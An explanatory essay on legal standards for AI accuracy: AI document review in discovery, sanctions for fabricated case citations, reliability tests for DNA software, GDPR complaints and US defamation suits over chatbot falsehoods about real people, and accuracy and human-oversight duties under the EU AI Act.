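With newer tools, lawyers describe in words what makes a document relevant and a language model classifies each document, so lawyers don't have to train the software on labelled examples. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 1 July 2026, a federal court in northern California let LinkedIn use one such tool, Relativity aiR. For each document, the tool gives a recommendation, the reasons for it and references to the supporting text, according to ComplexDiscovery. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the decision as one of the first to examine AI tools in discovery. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that the judge called the tool "a form of technology-assisted review", which brought it under the approach courts had used for more than a decade.

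The judge denied all three of the plaintiffs' requests: to stop LinkedIn from narrowing the collection with keywords before the AI review, to make it run the tool on the complete files of 19 people, and to make it disclose test results. Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the judge considered reviewing all those files disproportionate, and the firm notes the cost of the processing, storage and human review. The judge did order the two sides to discuss the keywords.

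When keywords filter documents before technology-assisted review (TAR), a sample of the documents the TAR tool discards doesn't include those the keywords had already removed. If the keywords let through 80% of the relevant documents and the tool finds 80% of those, the whole search finds only 64%, although a sample of the discards would put recall at 80%. A commentary in Law360 nevertheless cites a growing line of decisions that accept keyword filtering before TAR as part of a reasonable inquiry. That seems right where the keywords are good, but someone has to sample the documents they exclude to find out whether they are.

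The plaintiffs wanted test results, including the elusion estimate, the error rate and the number of human reviewers checking the tool. According to New York Law Journal (2026), the judge refused because LinkedIn had already disclosed what an earlier order in the case required, and because a party that wants to investigate the other side's search must point to a specific deficiency.

This puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because the best evidence of a deficiency is in documents that only LinkedIn can see. They may still notice a gap, such as a reply to an email that LinkedIn never handed over. The judge also had some reason to trust the process, since LinkedIn's reviewers sampled documents from each category that the tool assigned, according to Conventus Law. And courts reasonably want to avoid a separate dispute over how each side prepared its case. But lawyers who have already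 sampled the discarded documents could report the result with almost no extra work. Requiring them to do so would give the other side firmer grounds for argument than suspicion.

On 2 July, in *FTC v. Uber*, another judge in the same district ordered the side handing over documents to provide a sample of those it had marked as irrelevant while training its software. DISCO, a vendor of document-review software, says the result was different because the parties had not agreed on what to disclose and the side receiving the documents had made a specific challenge to the share that the software marked as relevant. Parties should therefore agree on the test, and on who will see its results, before the search begins.

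### Citing cases that exist

A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. This is formally another duty of care, but for citations it works as a per-case duty. Each cited case must exist and support the point for which the lawyer cites it, because a lawyer can look up a case in seconds and courts don't regard an inquiry that skipped this step as reasonable.

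In the best-known decision, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

A high accuracy rate is no defence, and it gives less protection than it might seem to. If an AI tool gets 99% of citations right and its errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. At 99.9%, the chance is still 3%.

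Two federal appeals courts have punished lawyers for such errors in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided on 18 February, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500. Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026) reports that the lawyer's reply brief contained 21 errors and that the judges found the explanations for them evasive and misleading. The court's opinion, by Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026), describes the errors as quotations, citations and assertions that the cited cases did not support.

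In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers whose filings contained more than 24 fake citations. Some of the sources they cited did not contain the quoted words, and others did not support the lawyers' point. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the lawyers had also misrepresented the lower court's order against them. The appeals court treated the fake citations as misconduct in arguing the appeal.

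The duty is the same whether or not a lawyer used AI, as a federal trial court restated in *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026). In a Nebraska case decided on 4 December, a lawyer admitted that two cases cited in a criminal appeal brief didn't exist, but denied using generative AI to write that part and could not explain where the citations had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court never determined their origin. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

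This makes special rules about disclosing AI use less important. The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text, but it decided against the rule, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). A certificate might remind lawyers to check the text, but they are already required to do so.

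### Fewer fake cases and subtler errors

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 involving licensed lawyers. About two-thirds of the cases were in the United States when Vaquill AI (2026) checked in October, partly because American court records are easier to search.

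The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, though recent decisions may take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI. Meanwhile, use of AI has been rising, at least among junior staff. In a survey of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026, 96% said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of AI-assisted filings with fake cases has therefore probably fallen faster than the number of new cases. Nobody can calculate that share from the database, because it contains only the errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

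Courts may also be less likely to notice the errors that remain. Many legal AI tools now search a collection of real documents before they answer. De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that, as a result, they invent fewer sources but may instead cite a real one that is out of date or omit a condition that changes its meaning. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points that their client didn't need to give up.

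Each of these errors needs a different check:

| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free citation search |
| The case exists but does not support the point | Reading the case |
| A court has overturned the case or set it aside | A service that tracks later decisions, usually paid |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

Software can do the first check on every citation in a brief. The non-profit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, offers a service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. The search works just as well when fake cases are rare, but it can't determine whether a real case supports the argument. At 15 minutes per case, reading the cases in a brief with 30 citations takes seven and a half hours, and a lawyer who has found no fakes in months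 will be tempted to skip it.

### The error rate in the Daubert test

When an expert witness relies on software, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the judge to decide whether the method is reliable enough for the jury to hear about it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it. The Court did not set a maximum error rate or make any factor decisive. A judge can admit a method that is wrong 5% of the time and leave the jury to decide how much weight to give it, or exclude one whose error rate nobody has measured.

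The side offering the evidence must show that the method is more likely than not to be reliable. This standard sets how sure the judge must be, so a method that is right 51% of the time would not pass merely because it is right more than half the time.

A judge also needs to know whether the error rate applies to the evidence in the case. In DNA analysis, for example, a swab from a door handle may contain DNA from several people, and laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to help work out whether a suspect was one of them. The leading program is STRmix. According to its developers' figures, cited in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), 91 American laboratories use it and it has contributed to more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

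The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA results would be if the suspect had contributed with how probable they would be if a stranger had. A ratio of 10,000 means that the results would be 10,000 times more probable if the suspect had contributed, not that the suspect is 10,000 times more likely to have contributed than not. If the suspect were one of 10,001 people who were equally likely to have left the DNA, a ratio of 10,000 would raise the probability that the suspect had left it from about one in 10,000 to one in two. If other evidence had already put that probability at one in two, the same ratio would raise it to near certainty.

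Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a complicated DNA mixture, but testers can mix DNA from known people and check whether the software gives high ratios to contributors and low ones to non-contributors. Errors are more common when there are more contributors, when there is less DNA, and when the contributors are related. STRmix can also give different ratios when it is run again on the same inputs. When New York City's laboratory ran one version repeatedly, the ratios stayed within a factor of ten of each other except for a four-person mixture.

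An error rate measured on clean two-person DNA mixtures is weak evidence about a degraded sample from five people. Jin and colleagues describe two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, in which judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. Comparing a sample with that range seems a better use of testing than arguing about whether an average error rate is low enough, but it depends on the laboratory having set such limits.

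### Audits that meet the standard

A 2020 standard, ASB 018, covers how a laboratory should test this software before using it in criminal cases. Meeting it can help get evidence admitted, since standards are one of the *Daubert* factors. In *United States v. Anderson*, the judge found that a program complied with the relevant standards and counted this in its favour.

Jin and colleagues checked five laboratory audits of STRmix, all they could find in a public collection, against the standard. They interpreted each requirement as generously as its wording allowed and concluded that all five audits could count as compliant. But none of the audits used the errors found to define which kinds of sample the laboratory should not analyze with the software, although setting such limits is a main purpose of testing.

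Jin and colleagues report that, in the Maryland State Police audit, the software's false positive rate reached 1.3% in some tests and its false negative rate reached 16%. The audit stated that the software had performed "as expected". At a false positive rate of 1.3%, the software would wrongly link about 13 of every 1,000 people who had not contributed to a sample, though many of those links might be weak. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, and a defence lawyer and a prosecutor might well disagree. The audit had no acceptance criterion for judging the error rates. ASB 018 defines validation as showing that a system meets "predetermined specifications", but does not require the laboratory to write any down. By contrast, the trial of the eye-disease program IDx-DR had to show error rates below stated limits, which its developer had discussed with the regulator beforehand.

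Sample sizes also varied. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures, while a New York audit tested 40. Even if the software had made no mistakes on 17 independent mixtures, its failure rate on five-person mixtures could still be as high as 16%. The standard calls for "sufficient" studies but does not define the word.

The audits also left out much of the human contribution. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can produce a wrong ratio. In New York's audit, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of the 40 five-person mixtures, and such underestimates led to several false negatives. Two of the other audits used the true number, which an analyst working on a real crime would not know, so their results may overstate how well the method works in practice.

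New York's audit also included a prediction that a trained analyst would notice and correct some of the software's errors, but no experiment tested this. A laboratory could test it by including DNA mixtures from known people among analysts' ordinary cases.

Jin and colleagues do not show that STRmix is unreliable. Their five audits may not be typical of the probably about a hundred that exist. Only one claimed to follow ASB 018, and three were older than the standard. Two members of the research team often testify as experts in cases about such software, which gives them unusual knowledge and a professional interest. Their narrower conclusion is that a judge who knows only that an audit complied with ASB 018 does not know how often the software is wrong on samples like the one in the case. This conclusion is still convincing because it rests on the wording of the standard.

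### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert testimony, but a party might present an AI's output without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. According to Bellin, no federal evidence rule squarely forbids such testimony.

A committee of judges and lawyers proposed a new Rule 707 to close a gap in the rules on AI evidence. The version published in August 2025 would require AI output offered without an expert to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. The committee received more than 70 written comments. Some called the rule unnecessary for now, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. Many also thought the term "machine-generated"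 evidence was too broad.

In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The new text, set out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. The explanatory note gives the example of convincing tests and objective studies showing "a low rate of error". A low error rate could also help when an expert can describe how developers trained a system but nobody can explain how it reached a particular result.

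The note does not define "low", which is sensible because the uses of AI vary so much. It also suggests that judges consider whether testers validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side had access to it. These suggestions are more useful than a number would be, and would address several of the weaknesses in the DNA audits. But DNA analysts normally testify as experts, so Rule 702 would apply to their evidence instead, and judges would have to ask the same questions under that existing rule.

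The committee planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were moving towards shelving Rule 707. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

### Who can check and who bears the error

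Software evidence in criminal trials does not face the strictest duty, even though its errors can do the most harm. A false DNA match can help send an innocent person to prison, while most fake citations waste time and money. Much of the difference in duties comes from the cost of checking, which is higher for software than for citations.

At one minute each, reading all 900,000 discarded documents in the earlier example would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. A duty to find every relevant document would make many lawsuits unaffordable, so a reasonable search with a sample is a fair compromise. But the side doing the search can gain from what it misses, and the other side may lose because of a document it never knew about.

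Looking up a citation takes very little effort, and the lawyer who files the brief is the first person able to do it. If the lawyer doesn't, the opponent and the judge have to, and the client may lose an argument, as happened in Nebraska. The error can also reach people outside the case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a fake case whose text appeared in two legal databases as part of a court opinion that discussed it, with citations that led to further fake cases. The publishers later replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

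Checking DNA software is expensive, and the defendant, who would be harmed by a false match, is poorly placed to do it. The defence needs an expert, and even then the audit may not contain enough information. One of the New York audits plotted the likelihood ratios for people who had not contributed to the samples, including several false positives, without giving the exact values. The laboratory, which has the software, samples and analysts, could test them together once and publish the kinds of mixture on which they are unreliable. This would cost far less than having each defendant hire an expert to look for the same limits.

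## Chatbot statements about real people

A chatbot such as ChatGPT will answer questions about almost anyone, and even a very accurate one will sometimes say something false. In the European Union (EU), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, accurate. American defamation law, which protects reputations, makes liability depend on whether the publisher of a false statement was at fault. A chatbot's false statement about someone may therefore break the law in the EU even if an American court would dismiss a claim over it.

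### The accuracy principle

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". It also requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The law firm Bird & Bird quotes the same wording from the UK's version. The first requirement reads like a per-case duty, because a false record about one person is still inaccurate however many records about other people are correct. The second is closer to a duty of care. Article 16 also gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

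The duty to correct applies to data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes" for which an organisation uses them. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU Court of Justice explained that wrong answers don't make a script inaccurate, because its purpose is to show what the candidate knew at the time. The script would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' papers. In *Deldits* (2025), the court applied the same test to a Hungarian asylum register that listed a transgender man as female. If the purpose of the entry was to identify him, it had to reflect the gender he lived in.

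The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, proposed in 2024 that accuracy matters more when users rely on a model for information than when they use it for inspiration, according to Fox Rothschild's *The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office has issued guidance on the accuracy* (2024). A model that summarises customers' complaints must describe the customers accurately, while one that helps game designers with storylines may invent things about real people. ChatGPT can do both jobs for the same user, but when a user asks it who a named person is, the user is plainly relying on it for information.

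### A guess labelled as a guess

The ICO calls a system's accuracy rate its "statistical accuracy" to distinguish it from the legal principle of accuracy. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) states that a system does not need to be 100% statistically accurate to comply with the law, because many outputs are only informed guesses about a person.

Suppose a shop's software estimates a 70% chance that a customer has children. If the shop records "has children", it will be wrong for about three in ten such customers, whereas "70% chance of children" can be a sound record even for a customer who has none. The ICO therefore tells organisations to label inferences as guesses and record which data and system produced them. Anyone a wrong inference may affect can ask to add information that counters it.

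Even with the label, the same guidance requires the system to be accurate enough for its use, and anyone who acts on a guess has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. The ICO is reviewing the guidance because UK data protection law changed in 2025.

This approach works well for predictions and estimates, but less well for a chatbot's statements about someone's past. A murder conviction is a matter of record. If a chatbot states plainly that a man was convicted of murder, readers have no sign that the statement is a guess, and adding "probably" would do little to help him.

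### A birth date and a murder

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. The organisation's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and could stop ChatGPT from giving it only by blocking everything about him. Christakis (2024) recounts in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* that OpenAI argued such a block would interfere with its freedom to inform and the public's right to know about a public figure.

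The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement, then decided that the case was not for Austria alone. The case moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European office, and the Irish Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the case as pending in late 2025, with no further steps.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. According to the complaint by noyb (2025), OpenAI sent him a template reply when he objected.

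In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which had since gained online search. noyb accepts in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it searched the web for people's names. This case is now also with the Irish commission, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

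Italy's regulator acted sooner, restricting ChatGPT in 2023. It lifted the restriction on conditions that included a way for people to have data about them corrected or erased, according to Chiara (2025). It later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the order in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court did not examine the alleged breaches and decided only that the regulator lacked jurisdiction.

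Ireland's Data Protection Commission may also be slow to answer complaints. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reports that the number of people contacting the commission rose by 45% in 2025, an increase largely attributed to people using language models to write their complaints.

### Whether a warning is enough

ChatGPT comes with a warning that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT, and its report appeared in May 2024. Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) quotes the taskforce's view that OpenAI's transparency measures help people avoid misreading the output but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

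The taskforce said companies must still tell users explicitly that generated text may be biased or made up, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. The law firm William Fry adds that OpenAI has to prove that its safeguards work.

The taskforce seems right that warnings are not enough. A warning may lead a careful user to check a false statement about someone, but the statement remains false, and the person described may never learn of it. The same warning appears whether an answer is true or false, so it does not help users decide which answers to check. A warning shown only with doubtful answers would be more useful, but it would need a reliable confidence score, which is hard to get for free text.

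Context may matter more to the question of whether a statement is personal data at all, which comes before the question of accuracy. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen argues that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. On this view, the law would probably not cover a murder in a story that a user asked for, but the answer Holmen received looked like a short biography and so appeared factual.

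### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In the leading American case, a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl suspected an error and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court dismissed the claim for three separate reasons.

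One ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had repeatedly received disclaimers, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. The disclaimers counted in OpenAI's favour, but only together with what Riehl knew.

The court also found no fault. To show negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. He argued instead that releasing a product known to make false statements was negligent. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reply that this would be strict liability, meaning liability regardless of care, and that OpenAI could not operate such a model without being liable for every mistake.

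As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not contest this. That description compares OpenAI with its competitors and gives no error rate. Goldman points out that OpenAI, as the market leader, more or less sets the industry's standard.

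The third reason was that Walters admitted to suffering no damage. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if somebody had believed the accusation and acted on it. Tedone (2026) expects the court's reasoning about readers to become harder to sustain as people trust AI more. A higher accuracy rate could thus help a developer show that it took care, but also make it more reasonable for readers to believe the remaining errors.

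Two later claimants alleged some of the facts that were missing in *Walters*. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over a false claim in an AI-written search summary that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company said customers had cancelled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta the same year, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and kept making false claims after he complained. Meta settled, so the case produced no ruling on whether a developer is at fault for leaving a known error in place.

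A defamation claim by Holmen would probably fail. He asked the question himself, and defamation requires that a statement reach someone other than its subject. Tedone notes that in England a claimant must also show serious harm, which is difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement. His GDPR complaint doesn't depend on either point, because the accuracy principle applies to the data whether or not anyone else has read them.

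### An impossible duty

If the accuracy principle must be met in every case, no chatbot that answers freely can be sure of complying, because a language model does not look up a stored record about each person. Christakis argues that applying the accuracy requirement in its traditional sense "may be neither feasible nor appropriate". He warns that fining a company for every error, even a harmless wrong guess at a celebrity's birth date, could deprive Europeans of useful products.

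noyb draws the opposite conclusion. Maartje de Graaf, one of its lawyers, says that a system whose output is not accurate and transparent "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". The duty then stays as it is, and the company has to limit what the system does.

OpenAI may be unable to guarantee a true answer about Holmen, but it can stop ChatGPT from answering questions about him, which is a good reply to the claim that compliance is impossible. Blocking answers about every person would also deprive users of many correct answers about politicians and historical figures. Blocking is much easier to justify for private people, because the model has few sources about them and the public has little need to know about them.

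Christakis describes using software to detect a name in a question, judge whether it belongs to a public figure and block the answer if it does not. But the software will make mistakes too, so some false statements about private people will still get through.

The second part of Article 5(1)(d) offers a more workable standard for such statements. In its complaint for Holmen, noyb argues that OpenAI "should have implemented every reasonable step" to ensure accuracy. Under that test, a regulator can ask whether OpenAI could easily have prevented the error and how quickly the company corrected it. The answers would differ for a wrong birth date and a false claim of murder.

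### Ways to correct a chatbot

Blocking a name is the quickest remedy, and little is lost when hardly anyone has reason to ask about the person, so it suits Holmen better than Schrems. It may also stop the chatbot from answering questions about other people with the same name. In 2024 Christakis hoped that filters would one day remove a single false claim and leave the rest, as Schrems wanted.

Online search lets a chatbot base its answer on published pages, so it can quote a person's birth date instead of guessing it. Search helps less if the pages are wrong or describe someone else with the same name. A chatbot may also misuse the pages it finds, as legal research tools sometimes do with the real documents they search.

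Retraining is expensive and may not work. According to noyb, Holmen could be sure that the false story was gone only if OpenAI retrained the entire model. But Jansen points out that such inventions do not reproduce errors in the training data, so there may be no false record to remove, and a new model could invent something else. The ICO's guidance on individual rights also treats errors in training data as usually less important than errors in data used to act on a person. Its example is a wrong delivery address, which may misdirect a parcel but would barely affect a model trained on it.

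Fine-tuning, which noyb requested, is cheaper, and OpenAI could test the result. If OpenAI asked the fine-tuned model about Holmen 300 times, in the various ways users might, and got no false accusations, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's answers to such questions contained one.

People can also ask OpenAI for a correction. Christakis quotes its privacy policy as saying that OpenAI may not be able to correct every error, and that people can then ask it to remove their data from ChatGPT's output. The taskforce noticed this shift from correction to erasure. Removal may be just as good for a private person, but it does little for a politician who wants voters to see a true statement.

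### What people can review

Nobody could check every statement before a user sees it. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day about private people, and one in a thousand contains a damaging falsehood. Spending five minutes checking each answer would take more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewers also often could not tell whether an answer was true, because there is seldom a public record that someone has not committed a crime.

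Reviewing a sample of answers is feasible. The ICO's *Statistical accuracy* asks organisations to write down the sampling method, the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate. But finding no damaging falsehoods in 3,000 answers would show only that fewer than about one in a thousand answers contain one, which could still mean 1,000 a day if the chatbot gives a million answers a day. Testers could get better evidence by recruiting volunteers who are not public figures and asking the chatbot about them in many ways, since the volunteers know the correct answers.

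Reading real conversations also intrudes on users' privacy. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI pays contractors to do this, and that the company collecting the data has to tell users under a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court.

Staff can review each complaint thoroughly because there are far fewer complaints than answers. A reviewer can ask the person for evidence, decide whether they are a public figure, choose between a correction and a block, and test whether the fix worked. The ICO also expects organisations to log each complaint and look for patterns, which may show that one kind of question keeps producing invented crimes. But people can only complain if they find out what the chatbot says about them. Holmen found out by asking the chatbot, but he could not see what it told anyone else.

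## Appropriate accuracy and effective oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates whole systems, whereas the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to data about individual people. Providers of "high-risk" systems must make them appropriately accurate and design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act sets no minimum accuracy rate and does not specify what share of a system's errors an overseer must catch.

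An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. One is that it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. The other is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under one of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

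The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses it. Most providers are allowed to assess their own compliance if they document it thoroughly. National authorities can check that compliance later and impose fines of up to €15 million. None of these duties applies before December 2027.

### What "accuracy" means in the Act

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. Under its third paragraph, providers must also state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the text).

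In June 2025, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write technical standards for the Act. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as a system's "capability" to do what its developers designed it to do. The Commission warned against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible measure of performance.

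This definition rules out the skin-cancer program that never flags anybody, because it has no capability to detect melanoma, however high its accuracy rate. The provider still has to decide how to measure this capability. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, how to carry out the measurement, and what result is good enough.

### Four choices that can change the verdict

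Suppose a provider compares two versions of a melanoma detector on 10,000 people, 100 of whom have melanoma. Version A flags fewer people than version B.

| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Healthy people referred, out of 9,900 | 198 | 792 |
| Accuracy rate | 97.8% | 92.0% |
| Precision | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89.0% | 93.5% |

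Version A has the higher accuracy rate and the higher precision, which is the share of referred people who really have melanoma. Precision does not measure how many melanomas a program misses. Version B has the higher sensitivity and the higher balanced accuracy, which averages sensitivity and specificity so that the healthy majority does not dominate the score. The provider could therefore present either version as the more accurate one.

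The provider could instead decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Version B misses 15 fewer melanomas and refers 594 more healthy people, so it is better if one missed melanoma is worse than about 40 needless referrals. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that anyone who sets such a figure assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of the health system, which is ethically controversial. But a provider that declines to set one still has to pick a version, and if it picks version A, it treats a missed melanoma as no worse than about 40 needless referrals.

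Providers often combine several measures into one score, and the way they balance the measures can hide this judgment. A common combination is the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × sensitivity / (β² × precision + sensitivity)

A higher β gives sensitivity more weight. At β = 1, version A scores 42% and version B 19%. At β = 2, which people often describe as making sensitivity twice as important as precision, version A still scores higher, with 59% to version B's 37%. Version B scores higher only when β is above about 5.4. An auditor who saw β = 2 in the documentation might wrongly conclude that the provider had prioritised finding cancers.

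Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the measures separately, so that outsiders can see what the provider gave up. The provider then has to set a minimum for each measure, which requires the same judgment. A minimum sensitivity of 90% would exclude version A, and a minimum specificity of 95% would exclude version B.

The third choice is how to measure performance, and the result depends heavily on who is in the test. Suppose the provider chooses version B, and of the 100 people with melanoma in its test, 90 have light skin and 10 have dark skin. The program finds 88 of the melanomas in people with light skin and 7 of those in people with dark skin. Its overall sensitivity is 95%, but for people with dark skin it is 70%, with a confidence interval from about 40% to 89%. If the provider had tested only people with light skin, it would have reported a sensitivity of 98%.

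The Act requires the technical documentation to include accuracy for specific groups of people. Developers can prepare for this with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. But the data soon run out when characteristics are combined. Two sexes, four age bands and three skin types make 24 combinations, which leaves about four melanomas for each in this test. Developers who match each characteristic separately may get the right share of women and the right share of dark-skinned people without including any dark-skinned women.

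Developers must also decide whether to divide the data by photograph or by patient. If they divide it by photograph, pictures of one patient can end up in both the training data and the test data, and the score may then overstate how well the program will do on new patients. Dividing by patient avoids this but makes it harder to balance other factors, such as the type of camera. Many developers estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new test sets from their existing data and measuring how much the score changes. Bootstrapping cannot show how the program would perform on people who are missing from the data.

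The last choice is the acceptance threshold. Suppose dermatologists find 90% of melanomas and the provider adopts that figure as its threshold. Version B passes if only its overall sensitivity of 95% has to reach 90%. It narrowly fails if the whole confidence interval has to, because the interval starts at about 89%. It clearly fails if the sensitivity for every group has to, because its sensitivity for people with dark skin is 70%.

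The right threshold also depends on the program's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a program for deciding who should see a specialist first might be acceptable even if it performs worse than the existing procedure. But they note that people may find an AI's decision harder to contest than a doctor's, which could justify a higher standard. If the program allows a kind of screening that nobody did before, there is no existing performance to compare it with.

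Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand, so they cannot lawfully set the thresholds after seeing the results. But where providers assess themselves, nobody else has to agree to the thresholds in advance. By contrast, the makers of IDx-DR, an eye-disease program, had to discuss theirs with the FDA.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work because high-risk uses vary so much. Their argument is convincing for the Act as a whole, but less so for a single well-defined task such as finding melanoma. The Commission's request allows for standards with "suitably defined levels" of accuracy for particular kinds of system, where justified. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still expect the standards to describe procedures and leave the hard judgments to providers. If they are right, Article 15 will mainly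 require providers to choose a threshold and defend it, rather than meet a set one. Even a demanding threshold would leave some matters open, since two versions of a system with identical scores can disagree about which patients have melanoma.

### What overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

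- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it is not working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

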